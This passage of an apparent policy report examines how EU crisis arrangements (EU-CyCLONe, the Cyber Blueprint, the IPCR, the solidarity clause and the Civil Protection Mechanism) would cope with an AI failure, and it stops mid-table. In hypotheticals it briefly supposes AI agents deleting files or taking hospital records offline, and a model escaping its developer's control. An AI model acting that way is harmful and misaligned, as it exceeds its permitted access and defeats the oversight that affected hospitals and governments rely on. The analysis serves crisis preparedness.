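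The outage fits the current definition of an incident because it made services unavailable. It also looks like a large-scale one, because it disrupted airports and hospitals in several countries. CERT-EU (2024) listed it among the month's notable disruptive incidents. Yet the following year, Ruohonen and colleagues still knew of no large-scale incident in Europe. Either the damage in each country was less significant than the press suggested, or officials use the term more sparingly than the definition allows.

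There seems to be no public account of what EU-CyCLONe did on the day of the outage. The network must report on its work every 18 months, and it submitted its first report (EU-CyCLONe, 2024) two days before the outage. The second (EU-CyCLONe, 2026) dates from February 2026 and carries the Council's LIMITE marking, which restricts its distribution. Keeping details of national weaknesses secret is understandable, but the secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the network helped during the most relevant precedent for a cross-border AI failure.

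### Exercises

Most of the public evidence on how the system performs therefore comes from exercises. EU-CyCLONe's members have held BlueOLEx every year since 2019 and CySOPex since 2021, according to ENISA's *BlueOLEx 2024 exercise* (2024). These exercises train members to share information and look for gaps in the network's standard procedures. The 2024 BlueOLEx tested the executives.

Cyber Europe takes place every two years and is much larger. In June 2024, about 5,000 people spent two days responding to simulated attacks on the energy sector. ENISA's after-action report, *Cyber Europe AAR 2024*, found that operators reported incidents effectively to their national authorities and CSIRTs, but that cooperation across borders was much weaker.

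In one part of the exercise, a gas storage incident affected two member states. Observers found no clear evidence that the authorities receiving the reports had asked about effects abroad. Some CSIRTs named other affected countries, but there was no evidence of how they had identified them. There was also no procedure for activating measures in a cross-border gas incident.

The electricity sector was better prepared because it has its own cybersecurity rules, which include a procedure involving the EU-CyCLONe authorities. The European Commission's *EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), the draft of the Cyber Blueprint, notes that these rules link the sector to both cyber networks.

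NIS2 should help with the first of these problems, since operators now have to flag possible cross-border effects within 24 hours. But a gas company may not know who depends on its gas two countries away, and a hospital is even less likely to know who else uses the same AI model, so the CSIRT will still have to ask about effects in other countries.

ENISA also reported that cyber authorities struggled to assess what the incidents meant for energy supplies. They would probably find a misbehaving AI model at least as hard to assess, and AI has no equivalent of the electricity procedure to help them.

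The participants were more positive, and 92% felt that the exercise had significantly improved their readiness, though this is a better measure of their confidence than of their performance. Among those who had played before, 12% considered themselves poorly prepared or not prepared at all, compared with 28% of newcomers. This difference is a modest argument for including AI officials in the next exercise, before they have to deal with a real incident.

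One aim in 2024 was to test how quickly the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe could communicate with each other. ENISA's published policy findings cover operators and national authorities but do not include a result for this aim.

The latest edition, on 10 and 11 June 2026, simulated attacks on ports and railways and was the first EU-wide test of the Cyber Blueprint. More than 5,000 people took part. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) says they included participants from the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. In the scenario, attackers interfered with port navigation systems and nearly caused ships to collide, stopped cross-border trains, and used ransomware against ticketing services. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) promised after-action reports on the lessons.

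ENISA built both scenarios around attackers, but the CrowdStrike outage a month after the 2024 exercise was caused by a faulty update. Responders to an attack can look for an intruder and shut them out. If an AI agent with legitimate access is causing the damage, responders have to recognise that one of their own tools is at fault, a problem that neither published scenario includes.

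## The Cyber Blueprint and the escalation of a cyber crisis

The Cyber Blueprint is the European Union's plan for how technical teams, EU-CyCLONe and ministers should work together when a cyber incident grows too large for ordinary handling. Ministers adopted it in June 2025 as a non-binding recommendation. It defines a cyber crisis but does not name anyone to decide when one has begun, and it does not mention AI.

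### Legal status

The Blueprint, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), replaced a 2017 Commission recommendation that predated NIS2, EU-CyCLONe and the Cyber Solidarity Act, which funds emergency help. In May 2024, ministers had asked for an update that would rely on existing structures. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025), the governments and agencies the Commission consulted wanted a clear, simple document that created no new bodies.

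If a government ignored the Blueprint and kept quiet about an incident, the European Commission could take it to court only if it had also broken a binding law such as NIS2. The Commission argued that a Council recommendation still shows the member states' commitment. This is a fair point because governments adopted this version themselves, whereas the Commission alone issued the 2017 one.

The Blueprint also gave EU-CyCLONe until June 2026 to draw detailed diagrams of who informs whom in a crisis. The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose a common set of secure communication tools, and the bodies that would use them have another year to agree on the set. If a crisis came next spring, officials in different networks might still be using incompatible tools for confidential calls.

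### The stages of a crisis

The table shows who acts at each stage. Under the Blueprint, shared assessment is part of the response. The High Representative is the EU's foreign policy chief, and a cross-border cyber hub is a joint monitoring centre of at least three countries.

| Stage | Technical level | Operational level | Political level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The CSIRTs Network and CERT-EU exchange information on threats | EU-CyCLONe and ENISA build a shared picture; the Commission plans exercises | The Council and the High Representative follow international developments |
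| Detection | CSIRTs, CERT-EU and cross-border cyber hubs spot the incident | EU-CyCLONe takes the CSIRTs Network's advice on how serious it is | No specific task |
| Shared assessment | The CSIRTs Network combines national reports, with ENISA's help | EU-CyCLONe assesses the consequences | The Council can ask for briefings |
| Response | CSIRTs help the affected organisations and look for the cause | National authorities limit the damage; EU-CyCLONe proposes measures; the Commission connects the sectors | The Council can decide on joint measures, including diplomatic ones |
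| Recovery and lessons | CSIRTs and CERT-EU help to restore systems | EU-CyCLONe lists the lessons; ENISA builds them into exercises | The Council receives the lessons |

If the disruption spreads from hospitals to railways, for example, the Commission should put each sector's crisis bodies in touch with EU-CyCLONe. It should also analyse the effects across sectors and propose options for a joint response plan. These tasks give the Commission the best overview of any body in the Blueprint, but it can only propose a response.

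The Commission would have no crisis body to call in some sectors where an AI failure could easily begin. Annex II of the Cyber Blueprint lists about a dozen mechanisms for health, but none for rail, drinking water, digital infrastructure or digital providers.

If the Presidency fully activates the IPCR, the Council coordinates the political response through it, while work continues at the other two levels.

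After a crisis, EU-CyCLONe should send its list of lessons to the CSIRTs Network, the Council and the NIS Cooperation Group, a forum for cybersecurity policy. ENISA can review an incident if the Commission or EU-CyCLONe asks, but only with the approval of the member state concerned. A government that handled an incident badly could therefore block the review.

### When an incident becomes a crisis

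Under paragraph 7 of the Blueprint, a large-scale incident becomes a cyber crisis when it escalates into a "fully-fledged" crisis that either stops the internal market from working properly or poses serious public security and safety risks in several member states or the Union as a whole.

The definition is partly circular, because it uses the word "crisis" to define a crisis. It also contains no numbers. If an AI agent took patient records offline in Austria and Slovenia, as in the earlier example, whether the incident qualified as a crisis would depend on how serious the danger to patients was and on whether two countries count as "several".

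A disaster in one country might not qualify as a cyber crisis. If a faulty AI agent disabled most of Malta's public services, the incident would count as large-scale because it exceeded Malta's capacity to respond. But it would be a cyber crisis only if it also disrupted the internal market or endangered people elsewhere.

The Council of the European Union does not name anyone to decide whether there is a cyber crisis. Neither the two cyber networks nor the Presidency has the task of declaring one.

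Under paragraph 3 of the European Commission's draft Blueprint, the rules for activating the IPCR would also have determined whether a cyber crisis existed, which would normally have left the decision to the Presidency. The adopted text drops this link, so the Presidency can activate the IPCR without anyone having declared a cyber crisis, and EU-CyCLONe can treat an event as a crisis while the IPCR remains inactive.

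The gap has limited effect because nearly all the steps in the Blueprint apply equally to large-scale incidents and to crises. One exception is the set of contact points with NATO, which the Blueprint intends for a cyber crisis. Dropping the link also helps because technicians and crisis managers do not have to wait for a political decision before they treat an event as serious. In an AI failure with an unclear cause, governments would do best to act as soon as the incident looks large-scale and decide later whether to call it a crisis.

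One stated purpose of the Blueprint was to explain what triggers the EU's crisis framework, but it does so less clearly than the draft did.

### How ministers changed the draft

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for an EU Blueprint on cybersecurity crisis management* (2025) contains the draft's table of roles. Ministers changed several of these roles before adopting the text.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
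|---|---|---|
| Deciding that a cyber crisis exists | Follows the IPCR rules | Nobody named |
| Keeping the responses of different sectors consistent | Commission | Council at the political level, Commission at the operational level |
| Informing the public | Council coordinates | Each government informs its own population and tries to coordinate with the others |
| Agreeing on a common classification | Governments, in the NIS Cooperation Group, within 12 months | EU-CyCLONe, within 24 months |
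| ENISA's help in handling incidents | No condition | Only on request |
| Europol | In the table of stages, for preparation and response | Missing from that table, but still on the list of relevant bodies |
| Recovery | ENISA, CERT-EU and the CSIRTs Network | Member states, Council, EU-CyCLONe, CERT-EU and the CSIRTs Network |

Most of these changes give more of the work to governments or to networks they control. But the adopted text also adds the Commission's task of proposing a joint response plan across sectors.

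Ministers also removed a suggestion that the EU make better use of trade bans against states that persistently carry out cyberattacks. They deleted the Commission's proposal that operators of critical services have a European backup for the system that translates website names into network addresses.

### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The Blueprint's most tangible resource is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies that ENISA keeps under contract to help with serious incidents. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the Reserve and, unlike the Blueprint, is binding.

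National cyber crisis authorities and CSIRTs can request help, and CERT-EU can do so for the EU's own institutions. Some non-EU countries that take part in the Digital Europe Programme, the Union's fund for digital technology, can also request it. A hospital would have to go through its national authority. The Act does not list the AI Office or the market surveillance authorities as users.

A government can request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for a "significant" incident, even if it is not large-scale. The government must already be doing what it can itself, and its request must describe the likely impact, the risk to other countries and the help it needs. National authorities can use the Reserve only for organisations in the critical sectors that NIS2 covers.

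ENISA assesses requests for support from member states and CERT-EU, while the Commission assesses those from non-EU countries. If several requests arrive at once, ENISA and the Commission jointly rank them by how severe each incident is, how essential the affected organisation is, and whether the incident could spread across borders. If two requests rank equally, a member state's request comes before one from an EU institution or a non-EU country.

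The Act gives ENISA up to 48 hours to answer a request for help, but under the Blueprint, help should be in place within 24 hours of the request. Only the Act is binding, so a hospital whose records are offline should plan for at least two days without outside help.

The Commission agreed to contribute €36 million to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve from the Digital Europe Programme, according to its *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). The money covers 2025 to 2027, according to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). The Act's articles on requests do not provide for a fee, so the Union appears to bear the cost.

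Split evenly, €36 million is about €440,000 per member state per year. That could pay for specialists at a few badly affected organisations, but probably not for thousands of manual repairs like those after the CrowdStrike outage. If a country doesn't need its share of pre-paid expert time, ENISA can convert it into preventive work, such as testing a power company's defences.

There is little public evidence of how well the Reserve works. In May 2026 it was active for all member states, but ENISA would not disclose which services it had provided or to whom, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. The Council has since opened the Reserve to Ukraine, according to Digital Watch's *EU extends Cybersecurity Reserve support to Ukraine*. Moldova already had access. The June 2026 Cyber Europe exercise included the Reserve for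 the first time, and players had to request help through ENISA's standard procedure.

In an AI failure, the Reserve would be most useful for work that security companies already do, such as cutting off an agent's access or restoring deleted records. Finding out why a model misbehaved requires different skills. The Commission can specify the types of service in the Reserve through a delegated act, a legal measure that fills in the details of an existing law, so it could add AI specialists without waiting for new legislation. The Reserve has €36 million for three years, so the Commission should probably choose these specialists carefully.

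### CERT-EU, Europol, diplomats and NATO

The EU's own institutions are a separate case. If an AI agent deleted files at the European Parliament, CERT-EU would coordinate the technical response. It keeps a list of experts it can call on in a major incident. It would share what it learned with national teams through the CSIRTs Network, and it supports the Commission in EU-CyCLONe. The Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board draws up the institutions' joint crisis plan.

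Europol, the EU's police agency, helps national authorities on request when they suspect criminals are behind a cyberattack. The Council of the European Union wants Europol and the CSIRTs Network to set up contact points so that investigators and technicians can share information quickly. A separate police protocol covers major cross-border attacks.

The Council can respond to attacks by foreign states with the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of joint diplomatic measures that includes sanctions. The High Representative prepares the options and ministers choose among them. Member states can also ask for help from the Cyber Rapid Response Teams, groups of civilian and military experts that some governments have set up together under the EU's defence cooperation.

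The Commission and the High Representative should also set up contact points with NATO for use in a cyber crisis. CERT-EU has had a technical agreement with NATO since 2016. Four member states, including Ireland, are not in NATO, so the EU cannot rely on the alliance to warn all its governments.

Europol and the diplomatic toolbox would be valuable if a group used AI to attack European power companies. They would be of little use if a company's own AI agent caused the damage by mistake, because there would be no criminal to arrest and no foreign state to sanction. CERT-EU and the Reserve could help in either case.

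### AI in the Blueprint

The terms "artificial intelligence", "AI Act" and "AI Office" do not appear in the main text of the Blueprint or in its two written annexes. The Commission's proposal did not mention them either. Annex III lists the EU laws since 2017 that matter for managing a cyber crisis but omits the AI Act, although the Act had been in force for ten months when ministers adopted the Blueprint.

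The Cyber Blueprint could cover AI incidents, because it uses NIS2's definition of an incident, which does not require an attacker. Unlike NIS2, it applies whatever sector or organisation an incident affects. An outage at an AI company with no reporting duties under NIS2 could therefore fall within the Blueprint.

The omission is a problem, even if a crisis plan should not single out particular technologies because they soon change. The Blueprint is largely a guide to who should contact whom, and an official who followed it step by step during an AI failure would reach CSIRTs, ENISA, Europol and perhaps NATO, but would find no instruction to call the office that supervises the model.

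The table of roles makes the problem worse because it gives the Commission tasks in preparation, response and public communication, but none in detection. That is reasonable for ordinary cyberattacks, which national teams usually see first. But the Commission's AI Office may be the first public authority to receive a report of an incident involving a general-purpose AI model.

Paragraph 47 offers a partial solution by recommending that all actors, within their mandates, pass on information that points to a possible large-scale incident. The Commission could reasonably apply this to reports that reach the AI Office, but the paragraph does not mention such reports and is not binding.

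Adding the AI Office to EU-CyCLONe's diagrams would be a simple improvement, since the network is supposed to update them when necessary. The Council could also issue guidelines on how to apply the Blueprint. Neither step would require ministers to amend the Blueprint itself, which the Commission does not have to review until 2029.

The published scenario for Cyber Europe 2026 had no AI element either. The Commission said the lessons from the exercise would help strengthen the Blueprint (Pisonero Hernández, *EU tests Cybersecurity Reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*). The next annual programme of exercises is due by 31 March 2027, and the Commission could include an AI failure in it.

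## The Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements

The country holding the Council Presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements (IPCR) when a crisis needs ministers' attention. The legal definition of a crisis is broad enough to cover almost any AI emergency, and the rules would let the Presidency act within hours. But the Council's published record shows no activation for a cyberattack or technical failure. Activation also would not give ministers any new power over an AI company.

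The IPCR is mainly a way to collect information and bring the right people together. According to the Council of the EU's *The integrated political crisis response (IPCR)*, the need for it became clear after the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Madrid and London bombings, and the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Governments agreed on a first version in 2006, replaced it with the IPCR in 2013, and wrote the rules into a binding decision in 2018.

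### What counts as a crisis, and who decides

*Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1993* defines a crisis as a situation with "such a wide-ranging impact or political significance" that it requires a timely response at the Union's political level. The crisis can have any cause and can start inside or outside the Union. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or affected countries.

This definition covers some AI failures that other EU laws miss. For example, the Presidency could treat the deaths caused by the faulty emergency-call software as a crisis even if the failure was not an incident under cyber law. It could also treat the theft of a dangerous model's weights as a crisis even if the thief had not yet used them, because political significance is enough to meet the definition.

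The Presidency decides whether to activate the arrangements. It must first consult the Commission and the High Representative, and the affected member states "as appropriate", but there is no waiting period. Any member state can request activation, but can force it only by invoking the solidarity clause, a treaty provision on mutual help in disasters.

The Council's secretariat, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service (the EEAS) can also agree to start the IPCR in its lighter, information-sharing mode, "in consultation with the Presidency". This could be useful in an AI emergency because the Commission's AI Office may know about a dangerous model before any government does. The three bodies do not need the Presidency's consent, but their officials would be unlikely to go against the country that has to chair the meetings.

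### The three modes

The Presidency can move between the two modes of activation at any time. Monitoring is a lighter option that does not count as an activation.

| | Monitoring | Information sharing | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Council secretariat, with the Presidency's agreement | Presidency, or the secretariat, Commission and EEAS together | Presidency |
| Web platform | Monitoring page | Crisis page | Crisis page |
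| ISAA reports | No | Yes | Yes |
| Round tables | Not part of this mode | Optional, mainly to follow events and judge whether to go further | Prepare proposals for the Council |

**The web platform** is a protected site where governments and EU bodies post reports. Only people designated by the member states, the Council's secretariat, the Commission, the EEAS and the relevant EU agencies can use it. A government could give access to someone from its market surveillance authority for AI, but is not required to. The platform can carry information up to the lowest level of EU classification, and anything more secret must be sent through other channels.

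**Integrated Situational Awareness and Analysis (ISAA) reports** give ministers and ambassadors a shared picture of the crisis. The Commission and the EEAS write them, guided by the Presidency on what the politicians need to know. Each report combines information from national crisis centres and EU agencies with an analysis of how the situation might develop. Member states only have to "endeavour" to contribute, and can withhold information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests. If two of the four countries in the emergency-call example sent nothing, the report might greatly understate the problem.

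**Round tables** are informal crisis meetings chaired by the Presidency. It must invite the Commission, the EEAS and the office of the President of the European Council. It can also invite affected member states, EU agencies, outside experts, international organisations and non-EU countries, so an AI company or the American or British government could attend. When the arrangements are fully activated in a cyber crisis, the Council of the European Union recommends that the Presidency consider inviting EU-CyCLONe.

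In full mode, the people at the round table draft proposals for action, and the Council then decides on them. A round table can also find gaps in the response and ask particular EU bodies to fill them and report back.

Between meetings, Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors in Brussels, oversees the work. It can meet much more quickly than ministers can.

The Presidency also decides when to end an activation, after consulting the Commission, the High Representative and, where appropriate, the affected countries. The Council of the EU has set no time limit on activations and no test for when a crisis is over. The activation for migration has been in full mode since November 2015.

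### The solidarity clause

Under Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Union and its member states must act jointly if a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a "natural or man-made disaster". The Presidency normally decides whether to activate the IPCR, but if a government invokes this clause, the Presidency must activate it in full mode immediately and keep it in that mode until the government withdraws its request.

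An AI failure without an attacker could qualify as a disaster. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision 2014/415/EU* (2014) defines a disaster as any situation that "has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property". The definition depends on impact, so nobody has to prove intent. An AI failure would also be man-made in the ordinary sense, since people build and install the software. The clause covers disasters inside the Union wherever they originate, so it could apply even if the faulty model ran on servers in California.

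The words "may have" could even cover a model that had escaped its developer's control but had not yet hurt anyone.

It would be harder to show that the country could not cope. A government can invoke the clause only if it has tried the existing national and EU tools and considers that the crisis "clearly overwhelms" its response capabilities. Malta would have a strong case if a faulty AI agent disabled most of its public services, even if the failure fell short of a cyber crisis. Germany would have a much weaker case if the same agent shut down ten of its hospitals.

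The clause is also a poor fit for slow harms, such as a chatbot gradually worsening its users' mental health, because it covers only a disaster's "immediate adverse consequences".

Invoking the clause would oblige the Commission and the High Representative to identify every EU instrument that could help, including military capabilities. They would also have to advise the Council on whether these were sufficient and, where appropriate, propose exceptional measures. Any funding has to come from existing budgets, and each government can choose how to help.

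The legal study *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union* places Article 222 among the treaty provisions that could form a core framework for EU emergency powers. That seems to overstate the importance of a clause that apparently no government has ever used. The Council of the EU attributes each IPCR activation on its published list to a decision by the Presidency.

Governments may avoid the solidarity clause (Article 222) because invoking it means admitting that they are overwhelmed. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France instead invoked the mutual defence clause, Article 42(7) of the Treaty on European Union, although the solidarity clause expressly covers terrorism. The Egmont Institute's *This Means War! Operationalising Art. 42.7 TEU* argues that governments should keep Article 42(7) for war and could use the solidarity clause for lesser events. On that view, an AI accident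 would clearly belong under the solidarity clause.

### How fast Presidencies have acted

Most of the dates below come from the Council of the EU's record. The date for the first COVID-19 activation comes from the Council's *Employment, Social Policy, Health and Consumer Affairs* (2020), a press briefing written at the time. The later web page, probably by mistake, puts that activation in December 2019, under Finland's Presidency.

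| Crisis | Start | First use of the IPCR | Full mode | End of activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration | 2015, no single date | October 2015, information sharing | November 2015 | Still active |
| COVID-19 | Late December 2019, first cases reported in China | 28 January 2020, information sharing | 2 March 2020 | 4 May 2023 |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 24 February 2022 | 27 February 2022, full mode | 27 February 2022 | Still active |
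| Earthquake in Türkiye and Syria | 6 February 2023 | February 2023, full mode | February 2023 | 2 May 2023 |
| War in the Middle East | 7 October 2023 | 16 October 2023, monitoring | 19 October 2023 | Still active |
| Interference in the European elections | No single date; voting in June 2024 | 24 April 2024, information sharing | Never | 25 June 2024, then monitoring for a year |
| Hantavirus | 2 May 2026, first alert to the EU's disease agency | 14 May 2026, information sharing | Never | 3 July 2026, then monitoring |
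| Ebola | 2026 | 1 June 2026, monitoring | Never | Not an activation |

The arrangements were activated three days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The invasion was clearly a crisis from the first morning, but an AI failure might look like an ordinary outage for some time, so activation could take longer.

The two disease outbreaks are a better guide because in both, officials started with a few unexplained cases. On 2 May 2026, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control learned of severe respiratory illness on a Dutch cruise ship carrying people from 23 countries (Eunews, 2026). Nobody had yet identified the hantavirus. Cyprus, which held the Presidency, activated the IPCR 12 days later.

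For COVID-19, information sharing began about four weeks after the first reports from China, and full mode followed 34 days later. Between 13 February and 5 March 2020, cases in the EU rose from around 40 to more than 3,500. According to the Council of the EU (2020), Croatia's Presidency cited deaths in the EU over the previous ten days and local transmission in many member states when it moved to full mode. If a Presidency also waited for visible harm in a fast-moving AI failure, most of the emergency could be over before full mode began.

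Health ministers met in an extraordinary session on 13 February, while the IPCR was still in information-sharing mode. They urged governments to advise people at higher risk and asked the Commission to look at ways to improve access to protective equipment. These requests were reasonable but fairly modest, given that the virus would soon lead to lockdowns across most of Europe.

Other cases suggest that a willing Presidency can activate the IPCR before much harm has occurred. Two days before Cyprus activated it over hantavirus, there were eight confirmed cases. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus activates EU's crisis response mechanism over hantavirus* (2026) reported that the disease agency rated the risk to the general population as "very low". In 2024 Belgium activated the IPCR about six weeks before the European elections, to prepare for interference. An AI emergency would therefore not need a high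 death toll to justify information sharing.

An existing activation also saves time, but there is none for AI. On 3 March 2026, three days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Cyprus held a round table under the 2023 Middle East activation. The EEAS and the Commission opened the next round table with briefings on conditions in the region, according to SigmaLive's *Cyprus IPCR meeting discusses Middle East crisis*.

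### Cyber and technology events

The Council's list of activations includes none for a cyberattack, a software failure or an AI incident, not even for the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

The closest case is the activation for the 2024 elections. A week earlier, the EU's heads of government had asked institutions and national authorities to cooperate on the risks of disinformation, "including through artificial intelligence". But the activation concerned foreign interference in general, with AI as only one possible tool.

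There may have been a monitoring page for a cyber incident that is missing from the current public list, which omits pages on Yemen and Nepal that the Council of the EU mentioned in 2018. The Council also noted that officials had practised responding to major cyberattacks through the IPCR, so they have some experience of running the process for a digital crisis, but apparently only in exercises.

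### What an AI emergency would require

Someone would first have to alert the Presidency to the incident. In a cyber incident, EU-CyCLONe is responsible for briefing politicians. No network of AI authorities has a similar role, so the warning would probably come from the Commission or an affected government.

The Commission and the EEAS would then have to write an ISAA report. The 2018 rules do not specify which Commission department should do this. The AI Office would be the obvious source for the sections on the model, while health or energy officials would know more about the consequences. EU-CyCLONe could contribute if computer systems had failed, and the EEAS would cover any involvement by a foreign state. Because the Commission has to produce the reports with its existing staff, the AI Office's small safety unit might have to brief ministers while still investigating the model.

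The AI Office could probably contribute some confidential company data. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, but it also preserves the rights and duties of the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings. This gives the Office a good argument for telling governments which model is involved, what it is doing wrong and how hospitals can protect themselves.

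Posting source code or detailed instructions for bypassing the model's safeguards would be much harder to justify. Dozens of officials might read the report, including staff of the Council and EU agencies, whom the exception in Article 78 does not mention. Coreper can also let partner countries see ISAA reports in a particular crisis. A cautious AI Office would share its conclusions but withhold the underlying files. It should settle this with the Council's lawyers in advance to avoid a dispute over trade secrets during a crisis.

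Ministers would then have several options, none of which depends on the IPCR itself:

- They could agree that all 27 governments will tell hospitals to disconnect the same software on the same day. Each government would have to carry this out under its own laws.
- They could urge the Commission to restrict the model under the AI Act, but could not order it to do so.
- They could impose sanctions if a foreign state was responsible, which normally requires unanimity.
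- They could adopt emergency economic measures under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, if the Commission proposed them.

Article 122 is the most powerful of these. *Managing Crises, Sharing Power* (Hollander and van Loon, 2026) explains that the article lets the Council decide by qualified majority, without the European Parliament, so one or two governments cannot block a measure. The Council used it during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and again in December 2025 to freeze Russian assets indefinitely.

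Article 122 concerns economic difficulties such as shortages, so it would suit an AI failure that cut supplies of electricity or medicines but would be a weaker basis for banning a chatbot. Hollander and van Loon also warn that frequent use of emergency clauses upsets the balance between the EU institutions, especially by sidelining Parliament.

### Whether the arrangements are good enough

The best argument for the IPCR is its flexibility. Its designers could not have listed in 2013 the crises that followed, yet the same few tools have been used for migration, a pandemic, an earthquake and two wars. A fixed list of triggers would probably have left out AI, as the Cyber Blueprint did.

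It is hard to tell how well those tools worked. The Council is supposed to draw lessons from each activation, but there seems to be no public evaluation of the IPCR as a whole. In February 2026 a Council working party on crisis preparedness discussed the Council of the EU's *Presentation on the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR) activities* (2026), but that document is marked LIMITE, which restricts its distribution. The public record contains the dates of activations, but little about whether anyone acted on what the round tables agreed.

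Hollander and van Loon used documents and interviews to study EU responses to suspected sabotage in the Baltic Sea, the migration crisis on the border with Belarus, and the energy crisis. They found a "jumble" of institutions and agencies involved in cross-border responses. In the Baltic cases, unclear legal and operational roles risked making the response less effective. They recommend a permanent coordination arrangement between the Council, the Commission and the EEAS. An AI emergency would also involve the AI Office and up to 27 national AI authorities, so their concern applies at least as strongly.

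Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also considers the present system too slow. "Our systems were made for a different world," she told the European Parliament in September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *EU chief wants joint response to cyberattacks, sabotage*). She proposed an Emergency Security Protocol, modelled on Article 4 of the NATO treaty, under which any member state could summon all 27 governments. This would remove the Presidency's control over whether governments meet.

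EUISS's *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026) is more sceptical about adding procedures, arguing that the EU already has enough and that the challenge is to combine them when a serious threat appears. It also asks who would prepare the options under the protocol, who would choose between them, and why this would be faster than the existing arrangements.

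The proposal concerns security threats such as sabotage, cyberattacks and drones, so it might not cover an accident caused by a company's own AI software. In that case, governments would still depend on the IPCR.

The IPCR does depend on the Presidency, as critics say, but the second route to information sharing and the solidarity clause both limit the problem. The criticism that it is slow is only partly fair, because the rules impose almost no delay. The slowness comes from governments that don't yet know, or don't want to accept, that they have a crisis. A right to summon ministers would not help a government that had not noticed the crisis.

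Better information would probably help. The IPCR platform can host permanent forums on particular subjects even when there is no crisis, and the Council's secretariat could open one for AI now. National AI authorities and the AI Office could use it to compare unexplained failures before anyone had to decide whether to call them a crisis.

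## The Union Civil Protection Mechanism

If an AI failure leaves hospitals without power or a city without clean water, the affected country can ask other countries for equipment and rescue workers through the Union Civil Protection Mechanism (UCPM), even if it does not know what caused the failure. The mechanism could supply generators and medical teams, but it has no specialists who could work out what went wrong with the AI, and its stocks could run short if many countries needed the same things at once.

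The mechanism dates from 2001 and now covers the 27 member states and ten other countries, including Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. It was activated 657 times between 2020 and 2024, about four times as often as in the previous five years, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Union Civil Protection Mechanism's rescEU reserve* (2026).

### What counts as a disaster

The mechanism's main law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (2013), defines a disaster by its actual or possible severe impact rather than its cause, much as the solidarity clause does. Article 1 expressly includes technological disasters.

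This definition of a disaster is probably the most useful one in EU crisis law for an AI emergency, because a government does not have to show that the AI system was high-risk, that the disruption was irreversible or that anyone's data was compromised. The one-day power cut and the faulty emergency-call software described earlier could therefore both count as disasters.

A country can also ask for help when a disaster is imminent. If a grid operator discovered that its control software was likely to fail within days, its government could request generators before anyone lost power.

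Article 2, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2011)934*, limits the mechanism to help with the "immediate adverse consequences" of a disaster, so it could supply a hospital with power but would not pay to replace its software. The article also requires a request for help, so the Commission cannot send aid uninvited, even if its own reports show that a country is in trouble.

### From request to delivery

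Suppose a faulty AI controller damages several substations in Latvia, and 20 hospitals are left running on backup generators with two days of fuel.

1. Latvia's civil protection authority tells the Emergency Response Coordination Centre (ERCC) what it needs.
2. The ERCC passes the request to the national contact points through CECIS, a shared online system.
3. Each country checks what it can spare and makes an offer.
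4. Latvia accepts or rejects each offer.
5. The sending countries dispatch the equipment. The ERCC coordinates delivery and may send a liaison officer or a team of experts.
6. The sending countries pay the costs at first and then claim money back from the Commission.

The share of costs the EU pays depends on the type of help. For firefighting aircraft from its own reserve, it pays all transport costs and 75% of operating costs when they fly within the participating countries. It pays all costs for deployments outside the EU and for rare, high-impact disasters. An AI-caused blackout might qualify as such a disaster, although the European Court of Auditors' examples are medical evacuation planes and equipment for chemical or nuclear incidents.

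The Mechanism does not depend on ministers activating the IPCR. A civil protection official in Riga, for example, could start the process at any hour.

### The voluntary pool and the rescEU reserve

A country in trouble can draw on four sources of help, starting with its own.

| Source | What it consists of | Must the owner send it? |
|---|---|---|
| National resources | The affected country's own services | Not applicable |
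| Mutual assistance | Offers that other countries make on the spot | No |
| European Civil Protection Pool | Teams and equipment that countries have committed in advance | No |
| rescEU | A reserve that the EU pays for and individual countries host | Yes, if nothing else is available |

The EU created rescEU in 2019, after the forest fires of 2017, and expanded it during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. It takes up about €2.9 billion of the mechanism's €3.7 billion budget for 2021 to 2027. At the end of 2025, 23 countries hosted parts of it. The reserve includes:

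- firefighting planes and helicopters
- medical teams, field hospitals, medicines and a medical evacuation plane
- generators and other energy equipment
- shelters, including container towns for 256 people each
- transport
- equipment for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents

Under the Decision, the Commission decides where rescEU equipment goes, including when requests conflict. It does so in close coordination with the country requesting the equipment and the country hosting it. This is one of the few operational decisions in a European crisis that the Commission takes itself.

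The reserve is somewhat weaker in practice than on paper. Six of the eight projects that the auditors sampled had been delayed. One of these, for two large transport planes, reached a key tendering milestone 27 months late. Much of the money came from the EU's temporary pandemic recovery fund, and in March 2026 the Commission still had not settled who would pay to maintain the stockpiles until the next long-term budget begins in 2028. Without maintenance, equipment such as generators may not work when hospitals need it. For one stockpile of medical and chemical-incident supplies, the host estimated that storage alone would cost €10 million and full maintenance up to €68 million.

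### What it could send after an AI failure

| Problem | Possible help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals have no electricity | Generators from rescEU | Past deliveries missed the 12-hour deadline |
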